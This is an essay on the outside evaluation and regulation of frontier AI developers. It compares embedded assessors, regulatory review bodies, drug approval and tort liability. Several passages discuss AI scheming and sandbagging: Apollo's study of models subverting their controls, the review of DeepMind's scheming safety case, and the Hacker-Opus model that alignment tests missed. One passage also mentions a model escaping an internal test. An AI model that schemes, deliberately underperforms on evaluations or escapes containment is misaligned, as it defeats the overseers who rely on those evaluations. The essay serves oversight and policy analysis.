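In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Each company chose its own assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work, and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

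A company that chooses its assessors can also refuse one. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body it had previously worked with, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

OpenAI's pilots are narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief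 executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

| | Charnock and colleagues' proposal | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Eleven weeks for the first assessment, with a promise of ongoing access | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
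| Access | Equal to that of comparable staff | Employee-like | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Company's right to redact | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Any non-public information, in METR's November assessment | Confidential information; OpenAI may also ask for a delay |
| Assessor's right to explain limits | Says whether redactions matter | Says whether redactions occurred and whether findings depend on them | Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work |
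| Company's response | Public plan and progress reports | No formal escalation procedure in METR's report on the March trial | Protocol on oversight and dispute resolution |

Anthropic's right to redact has already kept readers from checking most of the reasons behind a METR assessment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, an advance on the spring, when it could. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main estimate, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between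 March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not surprise it.

Even so, they learned that Anthropic was less sure in private than in its August statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. This matters because whether the pace has doubled helps determine whether Anthropic's stricter rules for Risk Reports apply.

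An assessor can have access to a company without being paid by it. METR took no money from Anthropic for this assessment, only free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR can afford to refuse fees because it has donors on a scale that few commercial auditors do. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

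Governments have begun to require or encourage audits, but companies will hire the auditors. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

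An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring large frontier developers, from 2028, to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. A developer cannot cancel the audit, but it writes its own framework and so has a large say in what the auditor checks.

No public body yet inspects auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The nonprofit would set standards with government approval, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Such a body is still under discussion, but the AI Evaluator Forum has issued a first standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and rules out payment that depends on results.

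### Whether staff can speak freely

Assessors need to talk to staff as well as read files. An engineer may know that a safeguard which looks sound on paper often fails, or that the files omit an incident. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust, saying an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said that the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job.

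The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. They also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out. These statements do not settle which account is true, but either way, colleagues who read about the case may well decide to say less to METR.

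Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves around assessors or move sensitive discussions to channels the assessors cannot see. They want agreements to preserve whistleblowing rights and protect the assessors from retaliation. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots, published five weeks after the dismissals, include a section on discussions with employees. The value of that section will depend on whether staff believe they can raise awkward facts without risking their jobs.

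### METR and the survey of 16 staff

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows what an assessor can find with partial access. It covers the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, where the company based its "very low" rating mainly on the survey of 16 employees because most of its tests of autonomy had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations, an internal review and some results from monitoring the pace of its research. The reviewers could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

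The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a probability below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1 percent, so the answers could not show that the risk was very low.

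Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up and reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

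METR also worried that questioning only the people with alarming answers could bias the result, although it saw no sign of strong pressure. The survey's wording may have had a similar effect, since the key question appeared under a heading about abilities the company did not expect to see. METR's experiments on programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people accurately judge how AI affects their work.

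METR could have raised some of its objections without private information. Anthropic reasoned that if a model could not fully automate research, the risk was low. METR answered that a model could still speed up AI progress enormously if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought that was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

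METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate but agreed with the report's conclusion. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use that had produced no credible account of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use is not available before a release. METR published its review in May, months after the model went on sale, so its findings could improve the next report but not the decision to release Opus 4.6.

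The review did have some effect. METR prepared a second version, expecting Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer. Anthropic asked for no redactions and did not use its veto.

### Google DeepMind's safety case, read from outside

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review done with almost no inside access. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's published case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

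DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

The reviewers cited two accidents to argue that serious damage does not require stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks were enough to cause the damage.

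CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Neither case shows how often ordinary checks would miss deliberate sabotage. But one clear counterexample is enough to weaken DeepMind's broad claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm.

The reviewers also found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim DeepMind needed, which was that the model lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test.

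Other problems came from missing information. The paper did not define severe harm, or specify which tools the model would have and which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They had to build their own account of how the model might cause harm, without knowing whether the company already had one.

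Barrett and colleagues called DeepMind's case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model, and they could criticize it because it was so open. An embedded assessor could have asked about the tools and the users on the first day. Any careful reader could have found the weakness in the argument about stealth without access to the company.

### Independence, expertise and methods

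Access does not make an assessor independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

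METR's record is some evidence that assessors with access to a company can stay independent. METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and later that the company had redacted most of the best evidence. But in both of its reviews of Anthropic's automated research, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. A harder test will come when an assessor concludes that a profitable model is too dangerous and the company disagrees. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, making them wait before they join a developer, and having off-site colleagues check their findings.

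Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on an audit's result, but they accept that an auditor may still soften a finding to keep the client. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. Auditors would find it hard to stay under that limit with so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues want progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. One possibility is to assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, which made pollution audits more accurate in an experiment in Gujarat, India.

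Qualified people are scarce. METR's autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, and METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, but let other experts contribute if they disclose their holdings. They also suggest training academic researchers and accrediting auditors. More assessors would mean more people with access to secrets. METR has reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Having assessors work on company premises and use company laptops reduces this risk.

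The methods are also immature. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in Hacker-Opus, a model strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An outsider running the same tests with full access would also have missed it.

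Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors should state their level of assurance and the conditions each conclusion depends on, and let the conclusion lapse when those conditions change. This would stop readers from treating a weak test as a guarantee, but it would not improve the test.

### The parts of the account that nobody checks

These assessors all examine claims about safety and security, but none has the job of adding up the benefits of a release, comparing the ways to release a model, or deciding whether to go ahead. METR did not assess Anthropic's two-sentence finding that its work passes a societal cost-benefit test, or the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. The assessors at OpenAI will study alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

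An error in the benefits can matter as much as an error in the risks. In the hypothetical release from the first section, suppose an assessor shows that full release carries a 3 percent chance of the $100 billion disaster, not 6 percent. Expected harm falls to $3 billion, and full release now has a net benefit of $2 billion, compared with $1.5 billion for restricted access. But if users would gain only $2 billion from full release, not the $3 billion the developer claimed, its net benefit is $1 billion and restricted access is still better. An assessor who looks only at safety would miss the developer's overstatement.

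This division of labour makes sense because people who can find a hole in an agent-monitoring system are not usually the right people to estimate the value of faster drug research. The auditing proposal covers a company's safety decisions, so an auditor could at least report which release options the managers considered and what evidence they had for each. Economists with similar access could check the benefits.

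Letting outside assessors block releases would be a larger step than giving them access to the company. If METR or Accenture could do so, a private body would be deciding which risks other people should bear, with no more public mandate than the developer has.

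## The case for a public authority

A public authority would have a mandate that private assessors lack, because legislators would create it by law, elected officials would answer for it, and courts could overturn its decisions. The case for giving it the final say over frontier releases is that those who impose a risk on the public for private gain should not also decide whether the gain is worth the risk.

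The principle applies even to an honest developer. Suppose OpenAI estimated every effect of a release correctly and found that the benefits exceeded the harms. If criminals then used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital would still have had no say in the decision to release it, and most of the benefits would have gone to other people. Voters have at least some control over an authority that accepts such risks on their behalf.

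Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI developers each choose their own limits. A single public limit would make their decisions comparable and bind a careful company's rivals too, at least within one country.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, partly because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and models can spread quickly. They considered letting a supervisory authority punish breaches of safety standards, and requiring a license to deploy frontier models and possibly to develop them. They also wanted the risk assessment to determine whether and how a model is released, from unrestricted access to none.

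Governments already run two kinds of institution that could serve as examples for a public authority on AI. One checks officials' analyses of the costs and benefits of new rules, and the other decides whether companies may sell new drugs.

### How governments check their own rules

An agency that wants to adopt a major rule first drafts a regulatory impact analysis, an account of the rule's costs and benefits. A separate body then reviews the draft. The reviewer's power over the decision varies widely between governments.

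In the United States the reviewer is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's budget office. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, agencies send OIRA their significant draft rules. Rules with an annual effect of $100 million or more need a full analysis. Unless the law requires otherwise, the agency must conclude that the benefits justify the costs. OIRA normally has 90 days to clear the draft, negotiate changes or return it with written reasons. If OIRA and the agency cannot agree, the president decides.

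OIRA rarely returns a draft. John Graham, who ran the office under George W. Bush, returned more than 20 in roughly his first year, an unusually high number. But the number of returns understates OIRA's influence, because agencies often change or withdraw a draft to avoid having it returned.

The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the European Commission's impact assessments, objects far more often. It has nine seats, five for Commission insiders and four for outsiders. According to the board's *RSB Annual Report 2023* (2024), a department normally submits its draft four weeks before a meeting. The members send back a list of weaknesses, question the department for about an hour and issue an opinion within days. After a negative opinion, the department must revise and resubmit the draft.

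From 2016 to 2023 the board gave negative opinions on 165 of 434 first drafts, or 38 percent. Only nine drafts received a second negative opinion, although some from 2023 had not yet been resubmitted when the board published its figures. The board believes that most resubmitted drafts have improved enough to pass. That is plausible, but a department can also learn to satisfy the reviewers without changing its policy. Bruegel's *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026) reports that, according to the board, only about 40 percent of assessments estimate costs fully, and fewer quantify benefits.

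Even after a second negative opinion, a proposal can proceed if a senior commissioner approves it. The Commission went ahead with a directive on companies' responsibility for their supply chains after two negative opinions criticised the directive's justification and its treatment of small firms. In February 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the directive, in a package that had no impact assessment.

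Many proposals never reach the board. The Council of the European Union's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026) counts 116 proposals in 2025 under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, of which 38 had an impact assessment. None of the 741 more detailed acts that the Commission published to carry out existing laws had one. These totals exaggerate the gap, since the Commission has to assess only proposals with significant effects, and most of the detailed acts were routine. The 48 proposals from the Commission's published work programmes are a fairer test, since they should normally have an assessment, but only 23 did.

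The Commission often explained the omission by calling a proposal urgent. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) examined three such cases and found maladministration. The Commission's grounds for urgency ranged from its leaders' changing priorities to protests against EU policies. In one case, it gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment. The Ombudsman observed that such a broad reading would let the Commission's leaders call almost anything urgent.

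The European Commission revised its system in April 2026. Its *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) argues that shorter, more focused assessments will allow more proposals to have one. Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) objects that the new grounds for urgency include "political context", and that the board cannot review whether a proposal is urgent. The same exception would be dangerous in AI, where a rival's next model is always weeks or months away, so almost any release can look urgent.

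The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee has less formal power than OIRA. Its members are independent economists and generalists from business and academia, according to the *RPC corporate report 2024 to 2025*. They rate the evidence behind ministers' proposals, but ministers can ignore a bad rating. In November 2024 the committee judged the impact assessments for the Employment Rights Bill unfit for purpose and rated eight of the 23 individual assessments red, but Parliament passed the bill a year later.

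The committee relies on publicity instead. Since 2023, it has published a statement whenever a bill reaches Parliament without an opinion that should have been available (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2025). It has also begun to review proposals earlier. According to *RPC publishes its corporate report for 2024 to 2025* (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2025), the committee now concentrates on the reasons for acting and the choice of options. That would be useful for AI, where a reviewer who sees the file early could ask why it compares full release only with no release.

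### How a drug regulator decides

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a company's assessment of a new drug, writes its own, and decides whether to approve the drug.

The company tests the drug in the laboratory and then, unless the FDA objects, on increasingly large groups of people. It pays for these trials and submits the results, including data on individual patients. The FDA's doctors, statisticians and chemists reanalyse the data, and its inspectors can visit factories and trial sites. The agency may also ask an outside committee for advice, but does not have to follow it.

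FDA staff then write the benefit-risk judgement, using a structured framework that Congress required in 2012. They describe how serious the disease is, what treatments exist, what the drug adds, what harm it may do and how doctors could limit that harm. On each point, they separate the evidence and its uncertainties from their conclusions, so a reader can accept the evidence and still dispute the conclusions. The agency can approve the drug, approve it with conditions such as restricted distribution or further studies, or refuse it and list what is wrong.

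The FDA often refuses applications. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs* (Sacks et al., 2014) examined 302 applications for new types of drug between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 at the first attempt and 71 more after resubmission, so more than half of those that failed at first had still not succeeded by the end of the study. Only about one in 18 of the drafts that the EU's board first rejected received a second negative opinion. The comparison is rough, because a department can rewrite a weak document but a company cannot change a drug's effects. Even so, the FDA's objections can keep a product off the market, while the board's mostly delay a text.

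The FDA considers less than a full cost-benefit analysis would. It ignores the drug's price and the company's profits, and it usually compares benefits and harms to the same patients. But in 2019 draft guidance on opioid painkillers, it said it would also consider harm to people who misuse the drugs without a prescription. An AI authority would similarly have to count harm to people other than the customers in nearly every release.

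### What would have to change for Astra

The impact analysis used for government rules cannot simply be applied to AI releases, because it puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. Presidents introduced central review to restrain government, so an agency has to show that a restriction's benefits justify its costs. Until then, companies can carry on as before. If officials had applied the usual method to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the agency that wanted to restrict the model would have had to write the analysis, and OpenAI could have released the model in the meantime.

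| | Major US government rule | New drug in the US | Frontier model in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the evidence | The agency | The company | The company |
| Who weighs benefits against harms | The agency, with OIRA's review | The FDA | The company, if anyone |
| Who can refuse | OIRA can return the draft; the president settles disputes | The FDA | The company |
| What happens if the evidence is inconclusive | The restriction does not take effect | The drug stays off the market | The company may release the model |

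The last row can decide the outcome. In the hypothetical release from the first section, full release is better than no release if the chance of a $100 billion disaster is below 5 percent. Suppose the evidence puts that chance anywhere from 3 to 7 percent. An agency that has to justify a ban cannot show that the ban is worthwhile, so the release goes ahead. Under a system like the FDA's, the developer has to justify the release and cannot do so with the same evidence, so the model stays off the market.

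Who should bear the burden of proof depends on the model. Banning a harmless model wastes its benefits, and most software needs no permit. The case for putting the burden on the developer is strongest when a mistake could be catastrophic and hard to reverse, as with published weights. A regulator can also avoid much of the problem by approving restricted access while it learns more.

Before a public authority could review Astra in this way, legislators would have to define what needs approval. A law covering only public release would miss internal systems such as Anthropic's Model 2. Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity would have been a reason to require a permit for internal use too.

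OpenAI would then submit a file with its test results, safeguards, known failures and evidence of benefits, covering the release options the authority had specified. The authority's staff would repeat the most important tests and write their own account. They would estimate how much Astra would help defenders find and repair flaws, how much it would help attackers, and how much of either kind of help competitors' models would provide anyway.

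The authority might well have restricted access, as OpenAI did. But it would have had to explain publicly why the benefits justified the remaining risk, and it could have required a different list of customers. A hospital group or a small country's security agency might deserve early access more than a large client of OpenAI. The approval could also expire after a few months or lapse if the model gained new tools, because a model, unlike a pill, can change after release.

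### What AI law requires now

No law in California or New York gives an authority this power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers' main duties are to publish a safety framework, publish a report before making a new frontier model available to others, send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model, and they do not have to show that its benefits exceed its harms.

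The law followed the California report from Bommasani and Singer's working group. The report's first principle was that AI policy should balance benefits and material risks. Legislators can apply that principle when they design a law and still not ask companies to apply it to each release. In an analysis, the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

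*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach. AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 leaves risk management to the companies and lets the state gather evidence for later laws. That is a reasonable first step, but the public bears the risks of current models in the meantime.

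Enforcement is also weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover breaches. The group campaigns for stronger regulation, but its description is fair for any problem that a company leaves out of its own reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the developer in the hypothetical release stood to make $1.5 billion.

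New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court applying that test might have had to consider the release's benefits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, and it now relies mainly on disclosure.

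The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a public justification, although the public may never see the developer's reasons. Developers that sign the code agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm across society) acceptable. They must give the EU's AI Office detailed reasons for that finding, including their safety margin and the conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. The margin should allow for later improvements in the model, abilities that tests miss, and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks often lack such a margin.

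The code is voluntary, but it helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Under the act, the Commission can fine developers and ask them to restrict or withdraw a model, so it can intervene in ways that California cannot. It does not approve models in advance. A developer can also give the reasons the code requires without mentioning any benefits, because it has to address only whether the risk is acceptable.

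None of the three laws therefore requires anyone to weigh the benefits of a release against its harms. Anthropic's two-sentence public determination in February went further than any of them required.

### Speed, expertise and capture

The FDA normally aims to review a new type of drug within about a year of submission. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic's most capable model changed from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and then to Mythos 5, so a year-long review would have ended after the model under review was out of date. Regulators can work faster if they start early. The FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's covid vaccine for emergency use 21 days after the application, having followed the trials for months. An AI authority could also review models quickly if its staff had access to them during training.

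Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how often the review improves the decision. Suppose the totals in the invented release cover one year, and a three-month review always leads to restricted access. Society then gets nine months of benefits, or about $1.1 billion instead of $1.5 billion. Without a review, the developer might choose full release, which leaves society $1 billion worse off. The review is worth the delay if the chance of the developer choosing full release is above 15 percent. This threshold would be higher if the reviewers sometimes made mistakes, and lower if they finished sooner.

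A deadline helps, but the law also has to specify what happens when the authority misses it. If approval is automatic, a company benefits when the authority is understaffed. If refusal is automatic, a government can ban models by cutting the authority's budget.

The authority would need people who can understand and test frontier models, and such people are scarce. *Trust but Verify* concludes that even California's more modest system needs a stronger supply of evaluators. An authority could hire METR or similar groups to run tests and make the judgement itself. It could also demand company records that METR can see only if the company agrees. This would solve part of the access problem, but the authority's staff would still need to know which records to ask for.

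Scarce expertise also makes capture more likely, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Fees from drug companies pay for well over half of the FDA's work on drugs. In June 2021 the agency approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's treatment, although none of its 11 outside advisers had accepted the main trial as good evidence that the drug worked. A congressional inquiry later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen. The inquiry could establish this because the agency had to hand over its records, which is an advantage of leaving the decision to a public agency rather than a company.

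People already move between AI companies and the bodies that shape AI policy. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and that an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. Another writer moved to the California office that receives developers' risk assessments. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report, and a state office needs staff who know the subject. But an official who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason not to block the release of its most profitable model.

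Licensing can also suit the companies it restrains, because a large developer can afford a long application more easily than a new competitor can. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write Anderljung and colleagues' case for regulation. This potential conflict of interest is a reason to require approval only for the few most capable models and to let people outside the industry help write the standards. It does not make the case wrong, and the paper itself warned against overregulation.

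Governments also have their own interests. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A government that wants a model for its own military or intelligence agencies is not neutral about whether the model should exist, though it may still judge fairly who else should have it.

### What public accountants leave out

Political leaders can also change how an agency decides and what it considers. In September 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was ready to tighten the limit on ozone pollution. President Obama asked it to withdraw the draft rule, citing the burden of regulation and the state of the economy, and OIRA returned it the same day. An elected president is entitled to set priorities, but the law did not allow the EPA to consider costs when it set that limit.

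Independent US commissions, such as those that regulate financial markets and communications, used to have more distance from the White House and did not have to send their rules to OIRA for review. President Trump ended that exemption with Executive Order 14215 in February 2025, except for the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates. Many economists had wanted central review of these commissions, some of which published little analysis of costs and benefits. But the order also required them to consult the White House on their priorities and follow the president's and attorney general's interpretation of the law.

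A new American AI commission would fall under the same order, even if Congress meant it to be independent. OIRA would review the commission's general standards but not its approval of a single model such as Astra, because central review applies to rules, not individual permits. Those approvals would be the commission's most important judgements, and they would have no outside reviewer except the courts unless Congress created one.

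Another order, from January 2025, required agencies to identify ten existing rules to remove for each new one, and to keep the total cost of that year's new rules below zero. This limit ignores benefits, so a rule that cost $1 billion and prevented $10 billion of harm would still need savings elsewhere to offset the $1 billion. The order also withdrew 2023 guidance that had allowed agencies to use distributional weights.

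The EPA then stopped putting a dollar value on some of the largest benefits of its rules. When it issued new pollution limits for gas turbines in January 2026, it put a dollar value on the costs to industry but not on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, although it still estimated the change in emissions. The EPA argued that its earlier figures had suggested more precision than the science could support.

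Leaving out the value of lives saved can reverse a result. In 2024 the EPA estimated that a stricter standard for fine particles would cost about $590 million in 2032, prevent up to 4,500 early deaths that year and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion. Under the new approach, the total would include the $590 million cost but no money value for the lives saved. Estimates of deaths at low levels of pollution may be uncertain, as critics had long argued, but that is a reason to publish a wide range, since omitting the value affects the total in the same way as assuming that nobody benefits.

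These cases weaken the assumption that a public authority would produce a complete account simply because it doesn't profit from the release. The gravest harms from AI are far more uncertain than those from air pollution. An authority that valued only what it could estimate with confidence would count the subscription revenue from a model like Astra and leave out the attack on a power grid. An authority that wanted to stop the model could just as easily leave out the faster drug research. A law could require the authority to publish a range of estimates for every major effect and explain each omission. It could also require a body independent of the government of the day to check the account, as some countries do with their budget forecasts.

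## The case for courts and insurers

A public authority can leave out harms that it cannot price or would prefer not to count. Under another approach, developers release what they choose without advance approval and pay for the harm that follows. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already works this way for most activities. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that tort law should be the main way to govern frontier AI too.

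Weil starts from external harm. A regulator has to work out how dangerous each model is and which precautions are worth their cost, and it usually knows less than the developer about both. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm has a reason to do this work itself, and to look for safety methods that a rule cannot require because nobody has invented them yet. Governments often tax external harm instead, but a tax on AI risk would need a measure of the danger each model adds, as tonnes of carbon measure a power station's contribution to climate change. Weil thinks it will be easier to trace harm to a particular model after it happens.

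### What a court would ask

Developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone their work foreseeably puts at risk, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in Lawfare. A developer that breaches this duty and causes injury or property damage is negligent and may have to pay.

The American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, gave the best-known test of what reasonable care requires. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier and nobody noticed the leak. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

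B < P × L

Hand held that the owner should have kept someone on board during daylight working hours, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

A court could apply the same test to the hypothetical release in the first section. Moving from full release to restricted access would cost the developer $1.5 billion of profit and users $1 billion of benefit, and would avoid $5 billion of expected harm. The total burden of $2.5 billion is less than the harm avoided, so full release is negligent. Withholding the model altogether would cost another $2.5 billion and avoid only the remaining $1 billion of harm, so the developer is not required to do so. It can choose restricted access, which is best for society, and keep its $0.5 billion of profit.

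That result holds only if the court counts users' lost benefits as part of the burden. If it counted only the developer's lost profit, withholding the model would cost $0.5 billion and avoid $1 billion of harm, so even restricted access would be negligent. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) defends negligence liability partly because it lets courts consider these wider benefits.

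Weil prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In the hypothetical release, that rule would lead the developer to reject even restricted access. Weil would solve this problem by subsidizing useful AI. Strict liability has one clear advantage over negligence, under which the victims of a careful release get no compensation.

A developer cannot defend a weak safeguard simply by showing that its rivals' safeguards are just as weak. Judge Learned Hand established this in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs' masters would have heard the forecast and taken shelter if they had had working radios. Only one line supplied its tugs with radios, but Hand still held the tugs liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. In AI, one careful developer's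 safeguard could therefore become evidence against developers that lack it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards can carry legal weight in the same way.

Product-liability law adds the risk-utility test for defective designs. A court weighs a product's dangers against its usefulness and usually asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a version that ends conversations encouraging suicide and directs the user to help. The injured person can therefore propose an option that the developer left out when it weighed costs and benefits.

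This test applies only if the court treats AI as a product. Another article in Lawfare argues that courts should, because AI can cause harm on a massive scale. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a product-liability suit to proceed over the design of Character Technologies' chatbot app. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability would still miss some dangers that negligence law can cover, such as a model escaping from an internal test.

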